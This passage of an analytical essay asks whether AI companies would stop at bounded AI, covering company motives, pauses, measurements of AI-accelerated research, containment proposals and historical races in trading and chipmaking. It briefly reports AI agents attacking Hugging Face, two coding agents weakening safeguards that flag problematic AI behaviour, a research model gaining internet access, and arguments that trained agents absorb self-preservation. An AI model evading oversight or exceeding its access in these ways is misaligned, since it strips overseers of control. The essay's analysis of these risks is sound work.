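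Cloud providers also have reasons to favour large models. Close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI. In AI Now Institute's *What if tech execs don't really need all these data centers*, Sarah Myers West, the institute's co-executive director, argues that it was no accident that the industry settled on very large models while cloud companies dominated the labs. Smaller competitors can't afford such models. A cloud company can therefore gain from the race even if the AI company renting its chips never makes a profit. However, it can rent the same chips to a hospital or an insurer, so it needs heavy use of AI more than it needs superintelligence.

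### What the companies say they are building

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Few customers outside the industry have a use for one. Its main value is in building better AI, so a company that had settled for its existing products would have little reason to want it.

Anthropic's plans seem similar. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz interprets the company's filing as making "closing the loop", the use of AI to build better AI, its core business plan. On his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Amodei, the company's chief executive, has since written in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it would be dangerous for any company to let AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He proposes a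 waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, which would slow Anthropic's pursuit of this plan but not end it.

Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, planned to build a safe superintelligence before selling any products, so it gave up the income from bounded AI. Its investors may still have expected a profit, but they can't have been counting on the interim returns that matter so much in the models of AI races.

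At other companies the word "superintelligence" is less informative. Meta and Microsoft both have teams dedicated to it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against a few companies and governments controlling the future, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). His proposal covers who should have the technology but doesn't specify how capable it should be. At Microsoft, Suleyman uses "superintelligence" to mean bounded AI. President Trump made the term vaguer still in September 2026 by ordering federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. That usage would cover even simple AI, such as a program that sorts tax forms. Research plans such as OpenAI's are therefore better evidence of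 a company's aims than the names of its teams.

### Profit, belief and power

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, says short-term profits drive the owners of AI companies. Researchers, he says, follow their curiosity without starting from a shared view of humanity's future (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*). Newport disagrees. After talking to people connected with OpenAI and Anthropic, he has come to think that a commitment to futurist ideas drives much of the companies' irresponsible behaviour. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and several co-authors listed profit, dominance and national security as motives.

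The accounts differ in what they imply about a company that has ample income from bounded AI.

| Main motive | What the company would do with ample income | What would make it stop |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term profit | Build the next model only if it soon pays for itself | New models that cost more than they earn |
| Belief in superintelligence | Spend the income on getting there | Deciding that superintelligence is impossible or too dangerous |
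| Dominance | Continue as long as a rival might get ahead | A secure lead, or rivals who also stop |
| National security | Continue as long as its government fears another country's AI | An agreement between governments |

Only the first motive fits the claim that companies will stop once further progress is no longer profitable. OpenAI's losses are hard to explain by short-term profit if that means annual profit, but owners can also gain by selling shares at a higher price long before the company is profitable. Basu mentions reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, over a hundred times its 2025 revenue. Investors who pay that much must expect enormous growth.

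Investors' expectations of growth give owners a reason to keep developing more powerful AI even when bounded AI is very profitable. Anthropic has described to investors how it could reach a valuation above $2 trillion. Suppose it stopped developing new models, kept all its present revenue of $68 billion a year, and turned half of that into profit because it no longer had to pay for research. At 20 times profit, it would be worth $680 billion, about a third of $2 trillion. Its owners would have a very profitable business but would lose most of the value they had hoped for. A company whose investors have paid for expected growth can't easily stop pursuing it, whether or not its managers believe in superintelligence.

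Newport's main example is from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He argues that OpenAI ran reckless experiments because it regarded a hacking test as a milestone on the way to superintelligence. But he acknowledges that OpenAI, which was considering selling shares to the public, may also have wanted a good score to impress investors. The example therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI acted out of belief in superintelligence or for profit. Newport's conversations with insiders might show this, but he doesn't say who they were or how many he spoke to.

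Decisions that cost a company money, such as Safe Superintelligence's plan, are better evidence of other motives. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz is less impressed, and thinks the company's filing plays down both the dangers of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic does tell investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But companies have to list their risks in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence of how much money Anthropic would give up to avoid them.

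Amodei also gives a reason to stay at the frontier that doesn't depend on income. He wants Anthropic to set an example on safety that other companies feel pressure to follow, a "race to the top". He has asked new employees to tell the companies whose offers they turned down which safety practices made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practices. He concedes that this works best if Anthropic leads the industry, and that leading also makes everyone move faster. A company that stopped at bounded AI would lose much of this influence. It would probably also lose researchers, since those motivated by curiosity or the prestige of building the best model could go elsewhere.

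The desire for power is harder to document, because people seldom admit to it. Emails released in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show some of what its founders told one another. In 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Two years later Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, objected that a structure under discussion might give Musk absolute control over AGI. OpenAI was a non-profit with no products at the time, so commercial income can hardly explain these worries. The emails fit Aguirre's view that companies are competing for power, although the founders presented themselves as trying to keep it from someone else. The emails are also limited evidence, because lawyers chose which ones to file.

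Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a company controlled by the founders will own a single special share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote but no right to profits. An independent trust chooses a majority of the board, and the law requires Anthropic to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose. The founders may want this control for its own sake, or to protect their mission from investors who care only about returns. Either way, Anthropic's leaders have more freedom than most executives to stop at bounded AI, but Amodei has made it clear that they don't want to. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he thinks people can build it safely. He writes that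 Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed powerful AI could be built safely.

The fourth premise, that no motive other than profit is strong enough, therefore looks doubtful for the leading companies. Nobody can tell yet how far they would pursue superintelligence without a profit, because investors have so far paid them to do what many of their founders wanted to do anyway.

### What the American and Chinese governments ask for

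The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* is titled "Winning the Race". In its foreword (reposted by Chiang), three of the president's advisers call it a roadmap to "global AI dominance". They don't specify what winning means. A country could dominate AI by building the first superintelligence, or by selling most of the bounded AI that the world uses.

In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". Basu sums it up as telling companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. The accord calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight boards, and mentions possible future laws only vaguely. It doesn't oblige any company to build superintelligence, but it removes one reason to hold back, because a company that races can expect the government's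 approval. The government is also a customer for bounded AI, and on the day of the signing Trump launched an AI-powered website for federal services.

China has put more emphasis on using AI throughout its economy. In August 2025, its State Council issued the "AI Plus" plan, which set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. President Xi Jinping has since spoken about making China the world's leading provider of AI. In *The real AI race isn't about models, it's about compute*, Mallaby compares this goal to the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Both policies reward companies for AI that is cheap, reliable and good enough for the job. A Chinese company could meet both policies' goals without approaching superintelligence.

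Chinese companies remain close to the frontier despite their focus on applications. Mallaby mentions several new Chinese models that compete with Western ones, and Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. China's focus on applications could be a serious commercial threat to an American company that stopped improving its models, because a Chinese competitor might be selling equally good AI for less within a year. But the same focus weakens the national security argument for continuing. If China mainly wants to sell useful AI to the rest of the world, the United States has less reason to fear that China will build a superintelligence first. However, a rival's published plans rarely reassure governments, and a Chinese company that became very good at bounded AI could later decide to pursue superintelligence.

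### Delays and pauses

AI companies sometimes slow down. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) nevertheless concluded that no company could slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage.

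Amodei made a similar argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wanted to slow down because AI was speeding up the development of better AI, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what poorly controlled agents could do. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would let companies take time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. Mowshowitz took Anthropic's filing the following month to mean that the company would admit outside evaluators on its own but wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did.

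Then, in November, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, without waiting for other companies. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage of Amodei's essay in which he says that no incident prompted the decision and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its trained parameters from theft. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, the delay could erase up to half its lead.

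The effect on AI progress is probably much smaller. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and pretraining can use the results when it resumes. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low, but even a week would be a small fraction of the six weeks.

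Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland expects this to matter more. If Anthropic did this the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes as a legal requirement would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures come from a single forecasting model with wide uncertainty. They suggest that a company that wants to slow down should restrict how it uses its best AI in research, since delaying one training run leaves most of the research unaffected.

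OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It later described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Around the same time, Altman postponed OpenAI's sale of shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". He may have worried that new shareholders would make it harder to pause training again.

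Both companies acted because of danger, and neither suggested that it was earning enough. Amodei says that pacing doesn't mean halting technical progress. Anthropic is holding back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, so it is giving up sales of its most capable AI while continuing to develop it. A company that had settled for bounded AI would instead sell all the models it had and cancel the next training run.

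Money probably made the delay easier. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and a company close to bankruptcy might not have risked a six-week wait. But Anthropic can use the same money to train the next model in January.

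## Whether bounded AI stays bounded

A company that decided to stop at bounded AI would still have to keep improving its products, because in most markets its customers would otherwise leave for better or cheaper ones. Three ordinary business decisions make it harder to keep the AI below superintelligence while doing so: building narrow products on a general model, selling customers more autonomy, and using AI to do AI research.

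### Narrow products on a general model

A company that sells AI for one trade can train a system for that trade alone or adapt a general model. Suppose a general model costs $10 billion to develop and $2 million to adapt to each trade, while a specialised system costs $50 million to build. Developing the general model is then cheaper only for a company with more than 208 products. A company that sells only AI for drug design and claims handling would spend less by building two specialised systems, unless it can rent another company's general model or download an open one, in which case adapting is cheaper even for a single product. The drug-design system stays narrow, but any rent the company pays helps fund another company's development of the general model.

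Sharing one model across many products also makes improving it more valuable. If a better version would add $10 million a year to the income from each of 1,000 products, it is worth $10 billion a year, although no single group of customers would have paid for it. The limit on each product's subject area also becomes weaker, because only instructions and filters enforce it. The model inside a product that handles insurance claims can still do chemistry and programming. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre warns that people can remove most safety measures from an open model, and generally do.

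A company that refused to build general models could still sell systems like AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and can't do other work. AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out by experiment, and its predictions now cover more than 200 million proteins. It succeeded because the question was precise and many examples with known answers already existed.

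The mathematical results of late 2026 came largely from general models. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song credited OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the main ideas behind a faster way to find the cheapest network connecting a set of points, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). Radar Digital reported in December that Google DeepMind had proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory, using agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that an internal version of Anthropic's Claude had settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades.

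Specialised systems were once competitive in mathematics too. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems built for mathematics reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, a version of the company's general Gemini model reached gold. A narrow system has no database of 170,000 original mathematical ideas to learn from, but a computer can often check whether an answer is right, so developers can train a general model by trial and error. The same models are useful well beyond mathematics. In January, OpenAI (2026) described growing numbers of researchers using its models to interpret data, speed up experiments and work on open problems.

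A company that gave up general models could keep much of the market for well-defined predictions, such as protein shapes or the toxicity of a compound, but it would lose most of the market for open-ended reasoning. A general model is not a superintelligence, and a company could in principle keep adapting the same one for years. But it has a strong reason to improve the model, because one improvement makes every product built on it better.

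### From assistant to agent

The best figures supporting Gwern's argument that agents save their owners the cost of human checking come from OpenAI's own staff. At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, that researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026). Daily use reached $2,400 in October, and $23,000 for a researcher at the 90th percentile, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports. The median researcher said they would give up 30 per cent of the team's computing power or 40 per cent of its headcount to keep their agents. The question was hypothetical and researchers don't pay for their agents, so customers might value agents much less. Part of the increase in dollar value may also reflect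 a switch to more expensive models.

Heavy use of agents makes it hard for a person to approve each step. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Even if the researchers had done nothing but supervise, they would have had only about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. But each intervention takes up customers' staff time, so a company can charge more for an agent that needs fewer.

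A company might try to avoid this by selling only assistants. The objection is that training an AI to be useful produces an agent anyway. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing a task, whatever steps it takes. On long tasks, a model earns more reward if it plans, persists and works around obstacles, as an agent does. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adds that models can absorb human goals, including self-preservation, from the text they learn to imitate. Staying switched on and gaining resources will help a system achieve almost any goal it pursues.

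Two OpenAI coding agents behaved roughly as this objection predicts when they weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI said the cause could be benign over-persistence, but also said it had no satisfying explanation. Two incidents can't establish that useful training always produces this behaviour, and the objection is much less convincing for short tasks. Planning doesn't help a model trained to translate one sentence at a time. A company could therefore keep its AI tool-like by training it only on short tasks, but it would give up the long jobs on which agents save the most labour.

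### AI that does AI research

AI research is largely office work. Researchers read papers, write code, run experiments and interpret the results. The universal office worker, the kind of bounded AI that could earn the most, is therefore also the kind most able to help build its successor. AI companies call the full version "recursive self-improvement", in which models design and build the next generation with little human help. Fortune (2026) reports that many AI safety experts fear it because work on controlling AI might not keep pace.

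Even a company with no plans to build superintelligence might change its mind as research became cheaper. In the first section's example, a company turned down a step that cost $15 billion and brought in $10 billion. If its own AI cut the cost to $8 billion, the step would be worth taking. The company could promise not to use its AI for this research, but its customers would include other AI developers, who could.

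METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has tried to measure how much AI R&D has sped up at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

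The main evidence that METR could publish is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from every developer lowers the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump and otherwise an unchanged pace. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes the acceleration much clearer.

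Whether AI caused the acceleration is harder to establish. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that guess. Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared how well several curves predicted results they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have invented that technique without AI's help, and METR agrees that other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

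METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If so, a company that studies this danger closely passed one of its own limits without recognising it. A company trying to limit its AI's overall ability could easily do the same.

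### How much faster the researchers are working

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why a doubling of progress implies that AI is making researchers much more than twice as fast. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and researchers find algorithms that use it better. If computing power contributes c to the rate of progress and algorithms contribute m, the total rate is c + m. Doubling the total without increasing c requires algorithms to improve 2 + c/m times as fast as before. That is 2.5 times as fast if algorithms previously provided two-thirds of the progress, and 3 times if they provided half.

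Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that the rate of algorithmic progress depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

With the same computing power, labour must then rise by the square of the desired speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra assumes that algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so she puts the present labour multiplier at perhaps 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. She compares a tenfold increase to researchers living through ten days for every day outside, which is worth far more than hiring nine colleagues for each of them.

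The answer depends heavily on labour's weight in the formula. If the weight were 0.7 instead of a half, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast would take only 3.7 times the labour, not 6.25. The process might also slow down. With a weight of a half, another tenfold increase in labour, with no more computing power for experiments, would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of only about 3.2, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra nevertheless warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

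### What agents finish by themselves

OpenAI tracks how often its agents complete the tasks that researchers give them. In September it explained that an AI classifier judges whether each task succeeded and that the results exclude cases with an uncertain outcome. The classifier also groups tasks by how long they would probably take a person. OpenAI's November report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), used an updated method, and EconoTimes gives the following rates of success without human help.

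| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for watching training runs for problems to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise can't be attributed to better agents alone. The 46 per cent figure also doesn't measure the share of AI research that agents can do, because researchers keep the tasks they don't trust to an agent. As late as August, high-level planning was a minimal part of the agents' output. OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottleneck, much as Jones's model of research predicts.

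METR's time horizons avoid this problem by using a fixed set of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025, although the newer figure comes from a test with longer and harder tasks.

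At that rate, the horizon would reach a working month of 160 hours in about nine months. An AI with a month-long horizon would succeed half the time at jobs that take a skilled person a month, which still wouldn't be superintelligence. Because the horizon is based on how long people take, it can't measure work that no person could do. A company could see its AI improve but couldn't use the horizon to determine when it had surpassed everyone.

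The tasks are also skewed towards work that a computer can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did much worse on the tasks in METR's update that call for judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is closer to these tasks than to fixing a program, and an AI that couldn't do it might speed up human researchers for years without replacing them. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. There is good evidence that bounded AI already helps companies build more capable AI, but the evidence is inconclusive on whether this will lead them to superintelligence.

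### Keeping three abilities apart

Aguirre proposes stopping short of AGI by not building any AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Systems with only one of these are the least worrying. A bidding program at an auction is autonomous, a small language model is general, and the Go program AlphaGo is highly intelligent in one narrow field. Systems with two of the three, such as a brilliant general adviser that answers questions but never acts, would be allowed but need careful management. For systems that act autonomously, Aguirre wants a guarantee that limits what they can do, with a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. Mathematical proof could supply the reason, but it currently works only for fairly short programs and simple properties.

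Aguirre thinks that people would lose "surprisingly little" this way, because AI tools can help the scientists who already exist, though he admits that cures would take longer. AI companies would lose more, since the rule is meant to prevent AI from replacing people wholesale. An AI office worker of ordinary ability is a borderline case. Aguirre accepts general systems at human level, but he wants enormous care with anything that approaches all three properties at once. This worker is already autonomous and general, so every improvement in its ability would bring it closer to the limit.

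The rule could also fail after a system is sold. The brilliant adviser lacks only autonomy, and a customer can supply some of that with a short program that carries out its advice and prompts it for the next step. Aguirre recommends combining components into larger systems that people can monitor, but someone who removes the monitoring may end up with the combination he wants to ban. He calls tool AI "probably manageable" as long as it stays comparable in power to the best systems of March 2025, when he was writing and the longest time horizon was about an hour.

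### Limits on computing power

Aguirre would back the rule with hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI. The training cap would limit how capable a model can become, and the cap on running it would limit how fast it can work. Governments could enforce the caps by law and through security features in AI chips, which only a few companies make. He expects the industry to remain enormous, because companies would invest in making smaller models better and more specialised. They would lose sales of products that depend on scale or speed, such as an AI that does a year's legal research overnight.

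Better algorithms would weaken a cap on training compute every year. If they halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, after five years a company could stay within the cap and train a model that would once have needed 32 times the permitted compute. If AI made algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, this would take two years. A fixed cap therefore delays superintelligence but can't rule it out. A government that wanted AI to stay bounded would have to keep lowering the cap, against the wishes of companies that had built their products around the old one.

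A limit on one model is weaker still. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59 per cent, but increased allocation to other models offset about 85 per cent of that decline. OpenAI concluded that computing power will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses" within its research. A company that capped its most capable model could therefore use most of the freed chips to develop others.

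### An AI without goals

Bengio and colleagues propose limiting an AI's agency but not its intelligence. Their Scientist AI has one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system does not aim to please anyone or change anything. They argue that it could still suggest hypotheses and design experiments for people to carry out.

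Their training method is meant to answer the objection that usefulness leads to agency. The objective doesn't depend on what happens in the world after the AI answers, so the AI gains nothing by influencing events. The objective also has only one best solution, the correct probabilities, and more computing power should bring the AI closer to it. They therefore expect a Scientist AI to become safer and more accurate as it grows, which makes it a poor fit with Aguirre's caps. To prevent self-fulfilling predictions, such as one about an election, people could ask the AI to predict what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist.

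A company selling only a Scientist AI would give up the income from AI that finishes jobs by itself. An insurer could ask whether a claim was likely to be fraudulent, but would still need an employee or another program to settle it. The design might also fail to prevent agency. Training with limited computing power only approximates the correct probabilities, and something resembling a goal could remain in the errors. A customer could also turn even a perfect Scientist AI into an agent by asking which of a thousand emails would be most likely to win a contract, sending that one, and asking again when the reply arrived.

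A Scientist AI isn't meant to stay below superintelligence either. One of the three uses that Bengio and colleagues propose is to help researchers build superintelligent AI more safely. Another is to serve as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's next action might cause and blocks the action if the risk is too high. AI companies may well want to buy the guardrail, since it would let them sell more autonomous agents to customers who don't yet trust such agents.

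## Past commercial races: trading speed, computer chips and airliners

No company has yet had to choose between relying on revenue from bounded AI and paying to develop superintelligence. But companies in other industries have faced a similar choice: whether to pay for the next step in performance when they already had a product to sell. Trading firms kept paying for more speed. Most chipmakers stopped pursuing the smallest transistors, though a few continued, and airliner makers stopped pursuing higher speeds altogether.

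### Faster trades for the same prize

High-frequency traders use computers to buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. Some of their profit comes from pairs of securities that should move together. For example, a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York both follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. When the Chicago price jumps, the New York price is briefly out of date, and the first trader to react can buy in one market and sell in the other at an almost certain profit. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) counted about a thousand of these opportunities a day, worth roughly $75 million a year.

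As trading firms invested in speed, the median duration of an opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011. The median profit stayed constant at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. Competition usually eliminates an easy profit, but here it only raised the speed needed to collect it. The number of opportunities depended on how much prices moved, and faster trading did not change that.

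A firm could still gain by getting faster, because exchanges process orders one at a time and the first to arrive takes the profit. Suppose two equally fast firms share opportunities worth $100 million a year, and a faster cable costs $20 million a year. If only one firm has the faster cable, it collects the whole $100 million. The table shows a firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars.

| Firm's choice | Rival keeps the old cable | Rival buys the faster cable |
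|---|---|---|
| Keep the old cable | 50 | 0 |
| Buy the faster cable | 80 | 30 |

Each firm does better by buying the cable whatever its rival does, so both buy and end up with $30 million each instead of $50 million. Budish and colleagues call the real race a prisoner's dilemma for this reason. Once both have the cable they are level again, and each has just as much reason to buy an even faster one. Faster cables don't increase the $100 million total, but getting ahead is worth another $50 million to a firm each time. In this example, the firms stop only when the next step costs more than $50 million.

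In 2010, Spread Networks finished a nearly straight cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million. It cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, and trading firms reportedly paid as much as $300,000 a month to use it (Romero, 2015, *The Need for (Trading) Speed*). Within a few years, microwave links had cut the round trip to 8.5 milliseconds and made the cable obsolete. Light needs about 8 milliseconds for the round trip, so there was almost no speed left to gain on this route. Firms looked for other ways to trade faster, such as building trading programs directly into hardware and renting space for their servers beside the exchange's own.

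The winning margins became extremely small. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, studied nine weeks of messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange from autumn 2015. The messages included failed orders, which show who lost each race and are missing from ordinary market data. The average large stock had 537 races a day, and the winner most often beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4 per cent of races, an order that arrived slightly later won because of random delays in the exchange's computers. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races. The average race was worth only about £2, or around £1,000 per stock per day, but the researchers estimated the worldwide total for shares at about $5 billion a year.

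Other investors pay for these speed races. A firm that offers to trade at a posted price may lose money to a faster trader before it can update the price, so it charges everyone slightly more. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut this cost of trading by 17 per cent.

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders over a short interval, such as one second, and fill them together at a single price. With a one-second interval, a trader who is one millisecond faster gains only if news breaks in the last millisecond before the cut-off, so the advantage loses 99.9 per cent of its value. More generally, a speed advantage of δ in an interval of length τ keeps only δ/τ of its value. In the example, a millisecond's lead would earn about $50,000 a year, and nobody would pay $20 million for that. Traders who learned the same news within the interval would also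 have to compete on price, which would pass the profit on to other investors.

No trading firm can make this change alone. An exchange can, but exchanges earn fees from firms that want their servers nearby, much as cloud companies earn money from AI companies that want more chips. By 2021, regulators had not broadly agreed on whether to intervene.

### A chipmaker leaves the frontier

Chips seem to support the claim better, because one company, GlobalFoundries, left the race and is now profitable. GlobalFoundries makes chips that other companies design. Chipmakers label each generation of their technology with a length in nanometres, and a smaller number generally means more tightly packed transistors. In August 2018, GlobalFoundries ended work on its 7-nanometre generation, months before it expected to complete its clients' first designs. Its chief technology officer, Gary Patton, said the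 decision was commercial, not technical (Shilov and Cutress, 2018, *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development*).

Too few customers wanted to pay for the new chips. The chip analyst Scotten Jones (2018) reports in *GLOBALFOUNDRIES Pivot Explained* that Tom Caulfield, who became chief executive that year, visited customers and found little commitment to 7 nanometres. Many never planned to use such advanced chips. Those that did would have needed more than GlobalFoundries could make, and there was concern that the project would take too much money from the older technologies. GlobalFoundries' largest customer, the processor designer AMD, had already designed its first 7-nanometre product for TSMC, a much larger Taiwanese rival.

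GlobalFoundries was also too small to make the chips cheaply. A new generation costs billions of dollars to develop, and a company with more sales can spread that cost over more chips. Chips are cut from silicon discs called wafers. GlobalFoundries was reportedly installing equipment to process 15,000 wafers a month, while the average plant of its type could process about 34,000. Caulfield said that even 12,000 a month would require another $3 billion, half of which the company would have to borrow.

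GlobalFoundries also could not develop one more generation of chips and then stop. Its customers would have asked for 5-nanometre chips and then 3-nanometre chips, and few would design products for a company that had announced it was going no further. Shilov and Cutress put the cost of a new plant and another generation or two at $10 billion to $15 billion. The company's owner, the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, had already spent over $20 billion on it and wanted profits. In an interview with Moore, *GlobalFoundries CTO on Why the Company Abandoned the “Bleeding Edge”*, Patton said it was "tough to get off of the R&D spending drug" and collect the revenue.

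The company was losing money when it made this decision. Its operating loss in 2017 was 27 per cent of its revenue, so it didn't stop because it was already rich enough to do without the next step. After stopping, it continued to lose money from 2018 to 2020. SemiAnalysis' *GlobalFoundries $GFS IPO* attributes these losses to underused plants, which ran at only 70 per cent of capacity in 2019.

GlobalFoundries was profitable by 2025, but its results (GlobalFoundries, 2026) look modest compared with TSMC's (TSMC, *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026; AP, *TSMC*, 2026).

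| 2025 | GlobalFoundries | TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.8 billion | $122 billion |
| Net profit | $0.9 billion | $55 billion |
| Net profit per dollar of revenue | 13 cents | 45 cents |
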